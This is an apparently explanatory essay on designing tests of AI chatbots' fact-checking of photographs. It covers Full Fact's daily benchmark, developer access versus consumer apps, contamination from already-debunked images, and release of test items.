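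But TRIED has no shared set of pictures and no scoring rule, so testers can't use it to compare assistants' error rates. It was also written for detectors and doesn't cover problems that arise in conversation, such as leading questions or invented searches. anlen and Wojciak advise against labels such as "real" and "fake" because they imply false confidence. This is good advice for detectors, which analyse only the file, but an assistant that has found the original on a news agency's website can justifiably call a photograph real if it also says whether the caption is true.

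Full Fact has moved from its trial to a regular benchmark. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises to ask leading models the same questions every day and publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a model expresses uncertainty and states its limits.

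Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to the whole country. Repeating the questions every day can catch changes in an assistant's answers that a single round of testing would miss.

The first report's questions ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and asylum support, so it tests general information and offers little evidence about pictures. Full Fact could extend the test with the kind of material it already checks, adding genuine photographs to balance the fakes. It would also need to score abstention separately, because a model can express uncertainty well and still abstain on the wrong questions.

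### Developer access or the consumer app?

OpenAI and Google criticised Full Fact's earlier trial for using developer access instead of the apps that most people use. Full Fact said it could not tell which version of a chatbot people were using in an app, so it sampled several Gemini models. It didn't specify a particular model for ChatGPT 5 or Grok 4.

Developer access makes a large test practical. A program can send thousands of questions, fix the model version and often record which tools the model calls. Typing 9,000 prompts into an app would take 300 hours at two minutes each. But an app may have different instructions and tools, such as Gemini's watermark check, and may process pictures differently. Results from a test that leaves these out may not apply to the app.

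Testing a chatbot only through developer access can make the public version look better than it is. In Renault and colleagues' comparison, Grok did better through developer access than on X.

Testers could run the full set through developer access and put a random sample of, say, 200 items through the app on the same day, uploading the actual files both times. If the verdicts closely match, the larger test is a reasonable guide to how the app behaves. If they don't, testers should give the app's results more weight, since those are the answers people receive. They should record the date, the name of the app or model, and the settings with each result.

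Companies that object to testing through developer access could give independent testers a version with the same instructions and tools as the app. Full Fact notes that Microsoft AI's chief executive has described broad agreement that AI companies should let independent auditors examine their systems. A company that refuses such access has less reason to complain that outsiders tested the wrong version.

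### When the answer is already online

A picture becomes an easier test item once a fact-checker has debunked it, because an assistant can find the article and repeat its conclusion. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models' accuracy on written claims more than tripled on average, rising by 233%, when researchers gave them relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

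A test that reuses last year's fakes may show improvement even if the assistant is no better at investigating new ones. Google's retest of Full Fact's claims had this weakness. Blocking fact-checking sites, as Wang and colleagues did, stops an assistant from looking up those sites' verdicts but does not remove what the model learned in training.

Testers can avoid both problems by asking the assistant about new pictures before anyone knows whether they are authentic. They would save each reply with the time and a copy of the evidence then available, and grade the reply days or weeks later, once investigators had established the facts. They should also judge whether the evidence at the time justified a verdict, because an assistant that said "real" 20 minutes after an explosion, with nothing to support it, may have been right by luck.

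Testers will never be able to confirm whether some pictures are authentic. Dropping all of these would leave a test of the easier cases, so the testers should publish how many they dropped and how often each assistant gave a firm verdict on them.

Publishing the test items lets outsiders check the grading but also lets developers train on the items. Testers could keep each batch private until they have finished with it, then release the pictures, replies and grades together. The released items would still be useful for a separate test of whether assistants find existing fact-checks. Grok failed such a test with the fake human chain in Iran. Better searching could fix that without improving its judgement of new pictures.
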